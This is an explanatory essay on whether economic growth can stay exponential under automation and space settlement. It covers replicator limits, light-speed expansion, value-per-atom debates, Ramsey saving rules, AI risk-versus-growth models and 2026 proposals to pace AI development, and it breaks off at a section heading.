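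The calculation's biggest gap seems to be that it tracks energy but leaves out the machines. For the swarm to grow 670-fold in five years, the mining machines, launchers and factories would have to double every six and a half months. Binder considers that rate possible on Earth with cheaper production methods, but it is much faster than the NASA factory's. The whole project needs 55 doublings from the first square kilometre, which would take 55 years at one doubling a year and 110 years at the NASA factory's pace. Both are much shorter than the 1,550 years it would take to reach that level of energy use at today's growth rate.

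Armstrong and Sandberg would then use some of the energy to send probes to other galaxies. The launchers stay behind, so each probe carries only a replicator and the rocket that slows it down on arrival. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, reasoning that a one-gram acorn can build a tree. The table gives the time a completed swarm would need to power all the launches if the launchers waste half the energy.

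| Rocket for slowing down | Mass at launch | Speed, relative to light | Galaxies within reach | Swarm time, 30-gram replicator | Swarm time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title depend on the 30-gram replicator, which no known engineering method could produce. With a 500-tonne replicator, close to Freitas's seed, the launches take thousands of years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies their weakest assumptions. The total mass that must be launched depends exponentially on both. The fission probe already needs about a million kilograms at launch for each kilogram it delivers, and it would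 need a hundred million if its exhaust were a quarter slower. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so about 31 probes have to leave for one to reach the most distant galaxies. If dangerous dust were ten times as dense, that number would be over 700 trillion.

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calls the 2013 plan an existence proof. The plan is fairly convincing as an argument that physics allows expansion on this scale, but much weaker as a guide to dates or costs.

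If all of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars were as bright as the Sun, they would allow another 38 doublings of the energy supply, though most are dimmer. Four billion galaxies of that size would allow 32 more. An economy that doubled every year would need all of this energy within 70 years of using up the Sun's output, but even light takes about 2.5 million years to reach the nearest large galaxy.

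## Can growth stay exponential when expansion is limited by the speed of light?

Self-replicating machines multiply exponentially only while each new one can find material, energy and space nearby. Once they have to travel for them, growth depends on how fast they can move.

### How replicators run out of room

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists the conditions for exponential replication. The machines need plentiful materials, energy and information, somewhere to put their waste, and freedom to spread out, and they must last long enough to copy themselves. If any of these is missing, the population may grow only polynomially (as a fixed power of time) or stop growing.

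Suppose square factories on the Moon can't move and can build copies only on the ground next to them. A factory in the middle soon has neighbours on all four sides and can't build more, so only those at the edge keep copying. The edge of a patch lengthens with the square root of its area, so the total grows roughly with the square of time. For one such layout, Freitas and Merkle give the total after n rounds of copying as 2n² − 6n + 8.

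| Rounds of copying | Factories, if all could keep doubling | Factories, if only the edge can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 20 | 1 million | 688 |

Starting at many well-separated sites or moving each new factory to empty ground would postpone the slowdown. The NASA team's projection of billions of lunar factories implicitly requires moving them this way.

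Probes spread through space in three dimensions, so they have more room. Freitas and Merkle consider probes that take 500 years to replicate, which gives growth of 0.2% a year, and that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. At first copying is the slow part, and there are plenty of empty stars nearby. But the number of stars within reach rises only with the cube of time:

stars within reach = (4/3) × π × (speed × time)³ × stars per cubic light-year

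Sandberg's *Space races* uses a density of 0.004 Sun-like systems per cubic light-year. At that density, exponential growth would exceed the number of stars within reach after about 8,000 years, when the probes have reached some 8.5 million stars. Growth then drops from 0.2% to 0.04% a year. Faster copying only makes growth hit this limit sooner. If the number of probes could double every year, travel time would limit growth from the start, even at nearly the speed of light.

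### Output at an expanding frontier

The earlier growth formula with a fixed factor can show what this means for output. Let the resource grow at a rate g_R instead of staying constant. With ᾱ again standing for the income share of machines and workers,

g_Y = g_A + ᾱ × g_Y + (1 − ᾱ) × g_R

g_Y = g_A / (1 − ᾱ) + g_R

If technology is constant, the first term is zero and output grows exactly as fast as the resource, however small the resource's share of income. Now suppose the resource fills a sphere whose radius grows at a steady speed, so that R = k × t³. It increases by 3k × t² a year, and dividing this by R gives

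g_Y = 3/t

| Years since expansion began | Growth per year | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26 years |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 260 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,600 years |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26,000 years |

The growth rate at any given date does not depend on how fast the probes travel, because doubling their speed multiplies the volume they have reached by the same factor, eight, at every date.

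These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. They are based on the assumptions that stars are spread evenly through space and that machines put each one to use the moment they arrive. The modeled economy also starts with nothing, whereas a real one would start with a whole solar system and take more than four years to reach another star.

Starting with a whole solar system's energy delays the speed-of-light limit for long only if the economy grows slowly. Suppose an economy has just captured the Sun's whole output and sends out probes at nearly the speed of light. If its energy use grows 2% a year, it can sustain that rate for about 800 years before it needs more stars than the probes have reached. By then, the number of stars reached is growing less than 0.4% a year. An economy that doubles every year needs a second star after one year, but no star is close enough for the probes to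 reach by then.

If technology keeps improving at 1.33% a year and the resource earns 5% of income, the first term of the formula would add 27 percentage points to annual growth at every date. Growth could then stay exponential, but only if people or digital minds could keep getting more value from the same matter forever.

### Settling the Milky Way

On Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy considers energy use that grows 2.3% a year. At that rate, the Milky Way's stars would last about 1,100 years beyond the point at which humanity had used up the Sun's output. (Murphy counts 100 billion stars instead of 250 billion.)

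Reaching them would take much longer. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) puts the minimum time to get to the far end of the galaxy at about 60,000 years. A 250-billion-fold increase over 60,000 years averages 0.04% a year, or one doubling every 1,600 years. Growth would be faster than average at first and slower later. It would also slow more than it would in a sphere, because the galaxy is a fairly flat disc. Once settlers reached its upper and lower faces, their resources would grow roughly with the square of time, at a rate of 2/t.

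The NASA engineer Harry Jones nevertheless claims in *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space* that expansion into the galaxy "would allow continuing exponential growth", but the paper's own settlement times contradict this.

| Ships | Time to fill the galaxy | Average growth per year | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed, no stops | 1 million years | 0.0026% | 26,000 years |
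| 1% of light speed, no stops | 10 million years | 0.00026% | 260,000 years |
| 1% of light speed, 500-year stops | 15 million years | 0.00017% | 400,000 years |

The lowest growth rate Jones considers elsewhere in the paper is 1.1% a year, about 400 times the highest average in the table. A million years at 1.1% would multiply the population by a number with more than 4,700 digits. Jones is right that exponential growth would fill the Earth and then the solar system within a couple of thousand years, and that continuing would require other stars, but even those would not be enough to sustain exponential growth.

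A weaker version of the claim does hold. Settlers who arrive in an empty system with a small factory could grow their economy exponentially for decades. There would always be new systems like theirs, but they would make up a shrinking share of the total. If a system takes 50 years to fill, about 1.5% of settled systems would still be filling 10,000 years after the expansion began, and 0.15% after 100,000 years.

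### Can value grow without more matter?

GDP measures value, which can grow without using more matter. For example, a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. A limit on matter therefore limits growth only if there is also a limit to how much value people can get from a given amount of matter.

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* estimates how soon growth would run into such a limit. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, even on a high estimate of its mass, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in less than 250 years.

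In a follow-up post, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky considers how this could happen. People might discover an experience that they valued at 10^71 times the world's yearly output. A one in 10^71 chance of having it would then be worth as much as the world's current yearly output. Karnofsky also imagines a year in which every second is worth a year of today's world output, and assigns one such year to every atom in the galaxy. He calculates that 2% growth would reach that total in 9,150 years. (He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this only shortens the time to about 9,000 years.) He says that none of this proves endless growth impossible. But if such valuable arrangements of matter exist, he expects a civilisation that understood them to build them quickly and then stop growing, rather than approach them at 2% a year for millennia.

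The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2009) that "economics is about value, not matter" and asked why growth of 1% or even 10% couldn't continue forever in simulated worlds. Hanson replied in *Limits to growth* (2009) with a calculation that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years. Even if it used every atom within a million light-years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10^140 times as well.

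Hanson used a gamble to show how good such a life would have to be. His example is a person at subsistence level whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. Today's average income is about 20 times subsistence, so moving up to it would multiply her satisfaction by about 4.5. An income 10^140 times subsistence would multiply it by 10^70. She should therefore give up a certain move to an average income for a chance to roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the richer life only if every one came up 1. Hanson doubts that any life could be worth that gamble.

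In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), Caplan replied by imagining a universe that contains one person and a perfect virtual reality machine that makes whatever he thinks of happen. Caplan asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours if he regards the virtual world as a good substitute for a real one.

Hanson and Caplan mean different things by value. Hanson measures the value of a life by what people would risk to get it, and he has in mind creatures with roughly human preferences. Caplan measures value by how completely a person's wishes come true, and assumes that this has no upper limit. But even if Caplan is right about his machine, it would produce one enormous jump and then stagnation, because a person whose every wish already comes true can't be 2% better off next year. The machine also needs computing power. Readers of Caplan's posts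 pointed out that the same computing power could support more minds instead of richer worlds, so limited resources would still have to be divided.

Hanson's argument also has a gap, since digital minds might have preferences quite unlike ours. Atoms may also be the wrong thing to count. Unenumerated's *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) suggests that there could be more "room at the bottom" than Hanson's estimate allows. Sandberg and Manheim calculate a much higher limit from how much information physics allows in a given space. For the region that people could reach in 100,000 years, the limit is 10^134 bits. Yet even if today's entire economy needed only one bit, and that need grew 2% a year, the economy would reach this limit in about 15,600 years. Counting bits instead of atoms raises the limit by a factor of 10^64 but doesn't quite double the time that growth can last.

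Sandberg and Manheim also imagine settlers converting the Milky Way's entire mass into 70-kilogram people who each produce 10^100 dollars of value a year. Compared with the present value of all human production today, the total after 100,000 years represents an average return of only 0.3% a year. If settlement takes 60,000 years, the return is about 0.5%.

Much slower growth is easier to defend. *This Can Go On*, a series of posts replying to Karnofsky, proposes a "simmer scenario" in which growth slows over the coming millennia but remains significant. *This Can Go On, Pt. 2* argues that if huge long-run growth seems absurd, our intuitions may be wrong. That is a fair objection to treating Karnofsky's arithmetic as a proof. At 0.1% a year, growth by a factor of 10^70 would take about 160,000 years, long enough for settlers to cross the galaxy. Hanson doesn't predict that growth will stop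 completely. Comments on Overcoming Bias quote him as expecting growth from innovation to have essentially ceased within a million years, after which the economy would still grow with "our slowly expanding sphere of resources".

### Racing for unclaimed stars

The 3/t formula assumes that settlers can use everything they reach. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that competition could make them spend most of it on reaching the next star first.

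In Hanson's model, nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star system, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Each colony grows for a while and then launches small ships, which he calls seeds. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive to found new colonies. A rival group could launch earlier or fly faster, lose 998 of its 1,000 seeds, and still double its number of colonies. Its descendants would soon occupy the frontier. Competition then favours groups that accept even heavier losses, until an average of only one seed per colony survives. At that point, the frontier moves at its maximum sustainable speed, and all of each colony's growth goes to replacing seeds that die on the way.

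Selection would favour sturdy seeds as well as fast ones. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the risk per light-year raises the survival rate to one in a million, and quartering the risk raises it to one in a thousand. It could therefore make sense for colonies to put a lot of resources into each seed. Hanson expects few inhabitants and large amounts of unused resources behind the frontier, because slow projects that fully exploit a system would not help anyone catch up with the leaders.

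Sandberg wrote his paper partly to test this conclusion, and he doesn't expect significant waste. Hanson's selection effect requires many generations of short hops. If probes can fly directly to distant galaxies, there are too few generations for reckless strategies to have much chance of taking over. The energy needed is also small compared with what there is to gain. Launching a 500-tonne probe, including its braking rocket, at 96% of the speed of light to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe would use about 1% of the Sun's mass, if the launchers could convert matter into energy perfectly. Beyond some speed, collisions with dust and gas make further acceleration nearly useless, which limits how much energy a racer would want to use.

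Racers may even arrive sooner if they stop to gather resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a destination 200 light-years away at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The other group can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct flight would take it 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and uses their energy for a faster launch, it arrives after 214 years.

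Waiting for better technology can pay for the same reason. A delay of d years is worthwhile over a distance L if

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

where v₁ is the speed available now and v₂ the speed available later. Over 100 light-years, an improvement from 50% to 51% of light speed justifies a wait of almost four years. Hanson finds a related result in some versions of his model: settlers should not leave until growth at home has slowed down.

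Sandberg's optimism depends on assumptions as strong as Hanson's. He assumes that nobody can profitably take a system from its owner, because the owner could destroy the resources first. He also assumes perfect energy conversion, which is far beyond any known engineering. With slower ships and short hops, Hanson's model seems to fit better, and the output available for consumption could grow even more slowly than 3/t. Sandberg also sees a danger in bad rules. Settlers who have spread too far apart can't enforce an agreement, so they would need to make one before leaving. He cites an estimate that using resources early, instead of saving them for the far future, could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30.

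### The expansion of space

Even cubic growth would eventually end, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating and carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow. Sandberg estimates that a probe traveling at the speed of light could reach at most 4.7 billion parsecs, or about 15 billion light-years. A probe that launches at half the speed of light and then coasts would cover about a quarter of that distance. If it stopped every billion years to refuel and speed up again, it would cover about half, giving it access to more than six times the volume it could reach by coasting.

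A simplified formula shows how growth fades. If space expands at a constant rate H, the distance a coasting probe covers, measured on today's map of the universe, is

distance = (v/H) × (1 − e^(−Ht))

where v is its launch speed. The volume within reach then grows at

3H / (e^(Ht) − 1)

which is close to 3/t for the first few billion years. With H at 5.7% per billion years, roughly its long-run value, growth after 100 billion years is about fifty times slower than 3/t. Total resources approach a fixed limit.

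Other civilisations could impose a limit sooner. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015) models civilisations that appear at random places and spread in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light until they meet one another. In Sandberg's version of the calculation, expanding civilisations that were typically a billion light-years apart would start to meet after about half a billion years. Nobody knows how common they are, but Olson's model requires them to be rare, since astronomers have seen no sign of any. It also assumes that the first civilisation to reach a region keeps it.

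Olson argues that the universe's accelerating expansion gives a civilisation a reason to move quickly, because more matter becomes unreachable over time. But the loss is very slow. The reachable distance shrinks by about one light-year a year, so a civilisation that waits a year loses roughly one part in five billion of the matter it could ever reach. Without rivals, even a tiny improvement in the probes would justify the delay.

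## Does the growth rate become a policy choice?

Governments have little control over long-run growth today. In Solow's model, a country that doubles its saving rate ends up 41% richer but eventually grows no faster than before. In a fully automated economy, growth would depend on how much output people reinvest and how many digital minds they create, and laws and taxes can affect both.

### Saving, taxes and limits on copying

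Growth in the AK model is sA − δ, where s is the saving rate, A is a machine's yearly output relative to its cost, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose A is 0.5 and δ is 5%. The table starts from a total output of 1.

| Saving rate | Growth | Consumption at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
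| 50% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 19 |
| 80% | 35% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 81 |

In less than four years, people who save 50% consume more than people who save 20%. People who save 80% consume much less at first, but within eight years they consume more than either group.

Taxes change growth through the same formula. If the government takes 20% of output and gives it to people who spend it, and everyone else saves half of what remains, growth falls from 20% to 15%. If the government invests the revenue in new machines instead, growth rises to 25%. In both cases, growth stays at the new rate for as long as the policy is in place.

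Land complicates this because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, an automated economy with a fixed factor behaves like Solow's, with land in place of labour. Saving again affects only the level of output in the long run, but the effect can be far larger. Doubling the saving rate eventually multiplies output by 2^(ᾱ/(1−ᾱ)), where ᾱ is the share of income that doesn't go to land. In Solow's model, where capital earns a third of income, the exponent is one half, which gives the 41% increase. With ᾱ at 95%, the exponent is 19 and output rises about 520,000-fold. If the economy was already growing at its long-run rate of 27% when the saving rate doubled, output after 44 years would be about 2,200 times higher than on the old path, so a government that plans in decades would see a change in growth.

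The number of digital minds is the other thing a society could choose. In semi-endogenous models, lasting growth needs a growing number of researchers, and until now that has depended mostly on how many children people have. Suppose instead that a law lets the number of digital minds grow by n a year, and that they already do nearly all the work. With Erdil and Besiroglu's weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for other capital, output grows at

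g_Y = g_A / 0.7 + n

If λ/β is one third and a constant share of the minds do research, technology grows a third as fast as the number of minds, so output grows about 1.5 times as fast as the number of minds. If the law limited growth in the number of minds to 1% a year, output would grow 1.5% a year. A limit of 5% would give output growth of about 7%, and a limit of 20% about 30%. If the law fixed the number of minds, output growth would fall toward zero.

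Owners could easily get around a limit on the number of minds by running each one faster. Limiting computing power would work better, but software improvements let the same chips do more work. If software efficiency kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, regulators would have to cut the permitted computing power by 60% every year to keep the amount of digital labour constant.

A society can also end up with a growth rate that nobody chose. Trammell and Korinek review models in which automation raises saving because it moves income from workers to owners of capital, who save more. In other models, retirees own most of the capital and would rather spend it. With A at 0.5, growth could be 35% with the first group of owners and 5% with the second.

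### How fast a patient planner would grow

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save if it cares about everyone's satisfaction over time. Suppose a planner postpones some consumption and invests it at a return r, after depreciation. Later consumption counts for less for two reasons. The planner may be impatient and discount the future at a rate ρ. People will also be richer by then, so an extra unit will add less to their satisfaction. If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of an extra unit falls at a rate of η × g, where η measures how quickly that value falls as people consume more. At η = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next unit, and at η = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter.

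Waiting pays as long as r is greater than ρ + η × g. The planner therefore saves more until the two sides are equal, which gives the Ramsey rule:

g = (r − ρ) / η

In the economy with A = 0.5 and 5% wear, the return is 45%. The table gives the growth rate the planner would choose, with the saving rate it requires in brackets.

| Discount rate | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% (98%) | 29% (69%) | 22% (54%) |
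| 10% | 35% (80%) | 23% (57%) | 17.5% (45%) |

Even a fairly impatient planner would choose very fast growth. To prefer 2% growth at η = 2, the planner would have to discount the future by 41% a year.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the rule using Binder's maximum growth rates as r. A maximum of 59% a year becomes 32%, which doubles output every 2.2 years, and a maximum of 95% becomes 57%, which doubles it every 1.2 years. These results fit an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10%. Published estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. A discount rate of 10% is high for a patient planner, but Binder notes that the chance of a catastrophe or political upheaval could make the future much less certain. With the same η and a discount rate of 1%, growth would be 39% or 63%.

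η is probably the least reliable part of the rule. Estimates of it come from people whose incomes grow a few per cent a year, and nobody knows how much a person would value another doubling of income after the first ten. If η rose as people got richer, they would choose slower growth. But with a 45% return, η would have to reach about 22 before a planner with a 1% discount rate chose 2% growth.

If households follow the rule themselves, taxes affect growth through the return on saving. A 20% tax on machines' output would lower the return from 45% to 35%. At η = 1.5 and a discount rate of 1%, households would save less, and growth would fall from 29% to 23%.

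A planner might also aim at something other than consumption. Ruan would judge an economy by how well it turns abundant production into good lives. That standard could justify slower growth if people and institutions needed time to adapt.

### Growth against the risk of catastrophe

The Ramsey rule treats a catastrophe as bad luck that would happen at any growth rate. The calculation changes if the technology behind the growth is itself dangerous. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society should keep using it as long as

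growth rate / yearly risk > v

where v is the value of a year of life, counted in years of average consumption. For the United States v is about 6, because a typical estimate puts a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The left side is 10, so the gamble is worth taking at first. But v rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less need of extra consumption. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

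| η | Consumption when society stops, compared with today | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2%, the left side would be 5, and society should never start using the AI, whatever the value of η. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", so the table is mainly useful for showing how much depends on η. At η = 2, much faster growth makes little difference. If the AI raised consumption by 30% a year instead of 10%, society should use it for 5 years instead of 4.5.

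This is because satisfaction has an upper limit when η is above one, however much people consume. Jones shows this most clearly in a second model, in which society takes the whole risk at once. The next table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
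| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At η = 2, infinite consumption is worth barely more than 10% growth, because utility from consumption has an upper bound. Longer lives are worth far more, because that bound doesn't limit the value of extra years. In the last column, AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and someone who could gain that much might reasonably accept a larger chance of dying early.

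A lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, widens the gap. With η still at 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but rises to 91% if the death rate halves.

I would not read that 91% as a case for haste, and neither does Jones's own caveat support it.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, but many people consider extinction much worse. The gain also comes from medicine rather than growth itself. A society that could get the same medicines more slowly and safely would have no reason to take the larger risk.

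In both models society either uses the AI or doesn't. Whether slowing down helps depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose the economy will double ten more times. If each doubling carries a 1% risk of extinction, the total risk is 9.6% at any speed. If each year carries a 1% risk instead, the total is still 9.6% at one doubling a year, but 26% at one doubling every three years. If a slower pace gives researchers time to halve the 1% risk per doubling, the total falls to 4.9%.

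Economists have argued for both fast and slow growth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that it may be best to grow quickly through a dangerous period. Ruan cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that gradual adoption can be better when the harms are uncertain. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, an online extension of Jones's first model, looks at pauses, and a correction from August 2025 finds that some pause is optimal for certain parameter values. The case for slowing down seems weak unless people use the extra time to make the technology safer.

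Safety work takes money as well as time. Jones's 2025 paper assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade, which spending could in principle halve. Under those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, though in a third of them the best amount is zero because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. The figures are large because official estimates put the value of an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

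In the economy with A = 0.5, spending 8.1% of output on safety would lower growth by four percentage points if all the money came out of investment. If it came out of consumption, growth wouldn't change.

### Why rivals may take the choice away

Ramsey's planner has no competitors. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size and could both grow 80% a year. One reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces about twice as much, and the gap keeps widening.

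| Years | Slower country's share of combined output | Growth of combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 31% | 68% |
| 5 | 12% | 75% |
| 10 | 2% | 79% |

The slower country has chosen its own growth rate but has almost no effect on the world's. The world's growth rate approaches that of whoever saves most. Hanson's space settlers face the same kind of selection.

Binder argues in a magazine article that competition makes a ban hard to sustain at every level of government. If one American state bans the robots, builders go to another. If the United States holds back and China doesn't, China soon has a much larger industrial base. Even if both held back, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the machines, and the temptation to abandon the restrictions would never go away.

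However, the slower country's output still rises about 55-fold in ten years, and its people consume half of it, while the people of the faster country consume nothing until their government changes course. The slower country does lose relative power, so the argument is strongest when countries fear conquest or compete for something in fixed supply. It is much weaker between countries that trust each other, such as Luxembourg and Germany.

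Some governments may also find it easier to save. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian regimes could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. Such a regime might win because it can hold consumption down without facing voters. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the idea that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The larger country has no such lead in Binder's example, where technology stands still and it has twice as many of the same machines, though twice as many drones could still decide a war.

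A country loses less by starting late than by growing slowly. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If the latecomer grows equally fast, the ratio stays at four, but if it keeps growing more slowly, the ratio rises without limit.

### When rules could hold

An agreement to grow more slowly would need inspectors who could catch cheating early. Suppose both countries in Binder's example promised to reinvest only half their output, and one secretly reinvested all of it. Its economy would be 10% larger than the other's after three months and 22% larger after six. Inspectors might well notice in time, because power stations, mines and steel mills are hard to hide, but better software would be much harder to detect.

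An agreement among most of the world to limit growth is not enough unless its members can also restrain outsiders. If countries with 80% of world industry held their growth to 40% while the rest grew 80%, the rest would catch up in three and a half years. The coalition would have to use that time to cut off something the others needed, such as advanced chips.

A dominant power could impose a growth rate on everyone, itself included. In the two-country example, the faster country would have 90% of combined output after five and a half years and could then safely slow down. But it would have gained that freedom by growing as fast as possible, and the rest of the world would have to accept its decision.

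Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could delay explosive growth but is "unlikely" to block it. They accept that AI has become easier to regulate in one respect, because training the largest models takes huge amounts of computing power in visible buildings. But they cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given result in image recognition halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, after six years a fixed limit on computing power would allow results that once took 23 to 256 times as much. The human brain shows that a mind can run on very little energy and data, so enforcement might eventually require surveillance of almost everyone.

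They expect AI rules to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Their historical example is England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s onward, and Parliament had given up by the 1840s. The comparison fits software well, since a thief can copy it, but fits chip factories badly because they are too large to smuggle. England was also trying to keep a technology for itself, so its experience tells us little about whether countries could agree to use one slowly.

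Erdil and Besiroglu also mention laws that would require people in certain jobs, such as those in courts and hospitals. Such a law could restrain long-run growth more firmly than a tax, because it would make human labour scarce again and restore the limit that weak links put on output. But it would have to reserve some tasks that factories need, since Binder's machine economy could grow just as fast if every judge and nurse were human.

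### The proposals of 2026

Current proposals concern AI development, not saving or the number of copies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter alone would not change growth or its timing. It is meant to make a choice possible later. The competition argument is a good reason to begin with international tools instead of national limits.

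Dario Amodei offers a more specific plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block dangerous training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from the rules that bind them. That is a reasonable worry about who writes the tests, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

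If an economy doubles every year, a single 90-day delay would make output 16% lower at every later date, but the economy would grow just as fast. Amodei's wait would apply to each much stronger model, so it could slow AI progress for as long as the rule lasted. If such models would otherwise arrive every six months, with the wait they would arrive every eight or nine months. Once machines could do all the work, however, factories could keep multiplying without better models, and the wait would no longer slow that part of growth.

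In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. Congress has not passed it. The magazine Reason objected in a November 2026 headline that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI".

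The act's effect on growth depends on its precursor list. A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow the AK economy, which only needs machines that match people. If the list also ruled out human-level digital minds, labor would remain scarce and growth would stay slow for as long as the ban held everywhere. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would weaken the feedback behind hyperbolic growth but still let machines build more machines.

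A tax on AI chips, which Jones raises as a way to fund safety research, would act more directly on growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a 50% tax would lower growth from 30% to about 23% if chips were the whole cost of a digital worker. If one country imposed the tax alone, its economy would be half the size of an initially equal rival's after about nine years. In Binder's example, a country that reinvests only half its output falls that far behind in less than two years. Mild restraint would therefore give governments much more time to reach an agreement.

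## When do existing growth models stop applying?

Any estimate of how a tax or a treaty would affect growth assumes that the formula behind it still holds. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a now-famous growth formula to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. It fails completely on a date that has just passed, Friday, 13 November 2026, when it gives an infinite population. Gibbs (2026) writes in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, but that the formula worked fairly well until about 1993.

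Simplified, the formula divides 200 billion by the number of years left until that date. With 66 years left, in 1960, it gives 3 billion people. With 33 years left, in 1993, it gives 6 billion, which the world reached in 1999. Each doubling takes half the time that remains, so the next one would have taken about five years from 2016 and about five months from the end of 2025. (*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives nearly the same doubling times.) The formula predicts 230 billion people by the end of 2025. The actual population was just over 8 billion because people had chosen to have fewer children, which the formula did not account for.

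### When the feedback loop changes

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the same change ended a much longer acceleration. In the data he uses, growth of world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He attributes this acceleration, which he says ended around 1880, to the same loop between people, ideas and output that Karnofsky describes.

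AI that could replace human workers would restart the feedback loop. Davidson gave more than a 30% chance that such AI would arrive in time to matter this century, and more than a one in three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Together, these imply a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. The 30% estimate predates ChatGPT and looks low today. Without such AI, he expected economic growth to slow as population growth slowed.

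Davidson's report also suggests that the steady growth of the past 150 years may be temporary. In most models that explain where technology comes from, growth stays exponential only if some parameter has exactly the right value. Otherwise it speeds up or slows down. Davidson allows that market forces might keep the parameter at that value.

Extrapolating the growth trend without considering what causes it gives poor forecasts. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took 6,400 years, and the second took about 500, which is 13 times faster. At the same ratio, the third would have taken about 40 years and growth would have reached 30% a year in the 1940s, which did not happen. Checking each link in the feedback loop that drives growth is safer, for example whether extra output still leads to extra workers.

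### Hanson's growth modes

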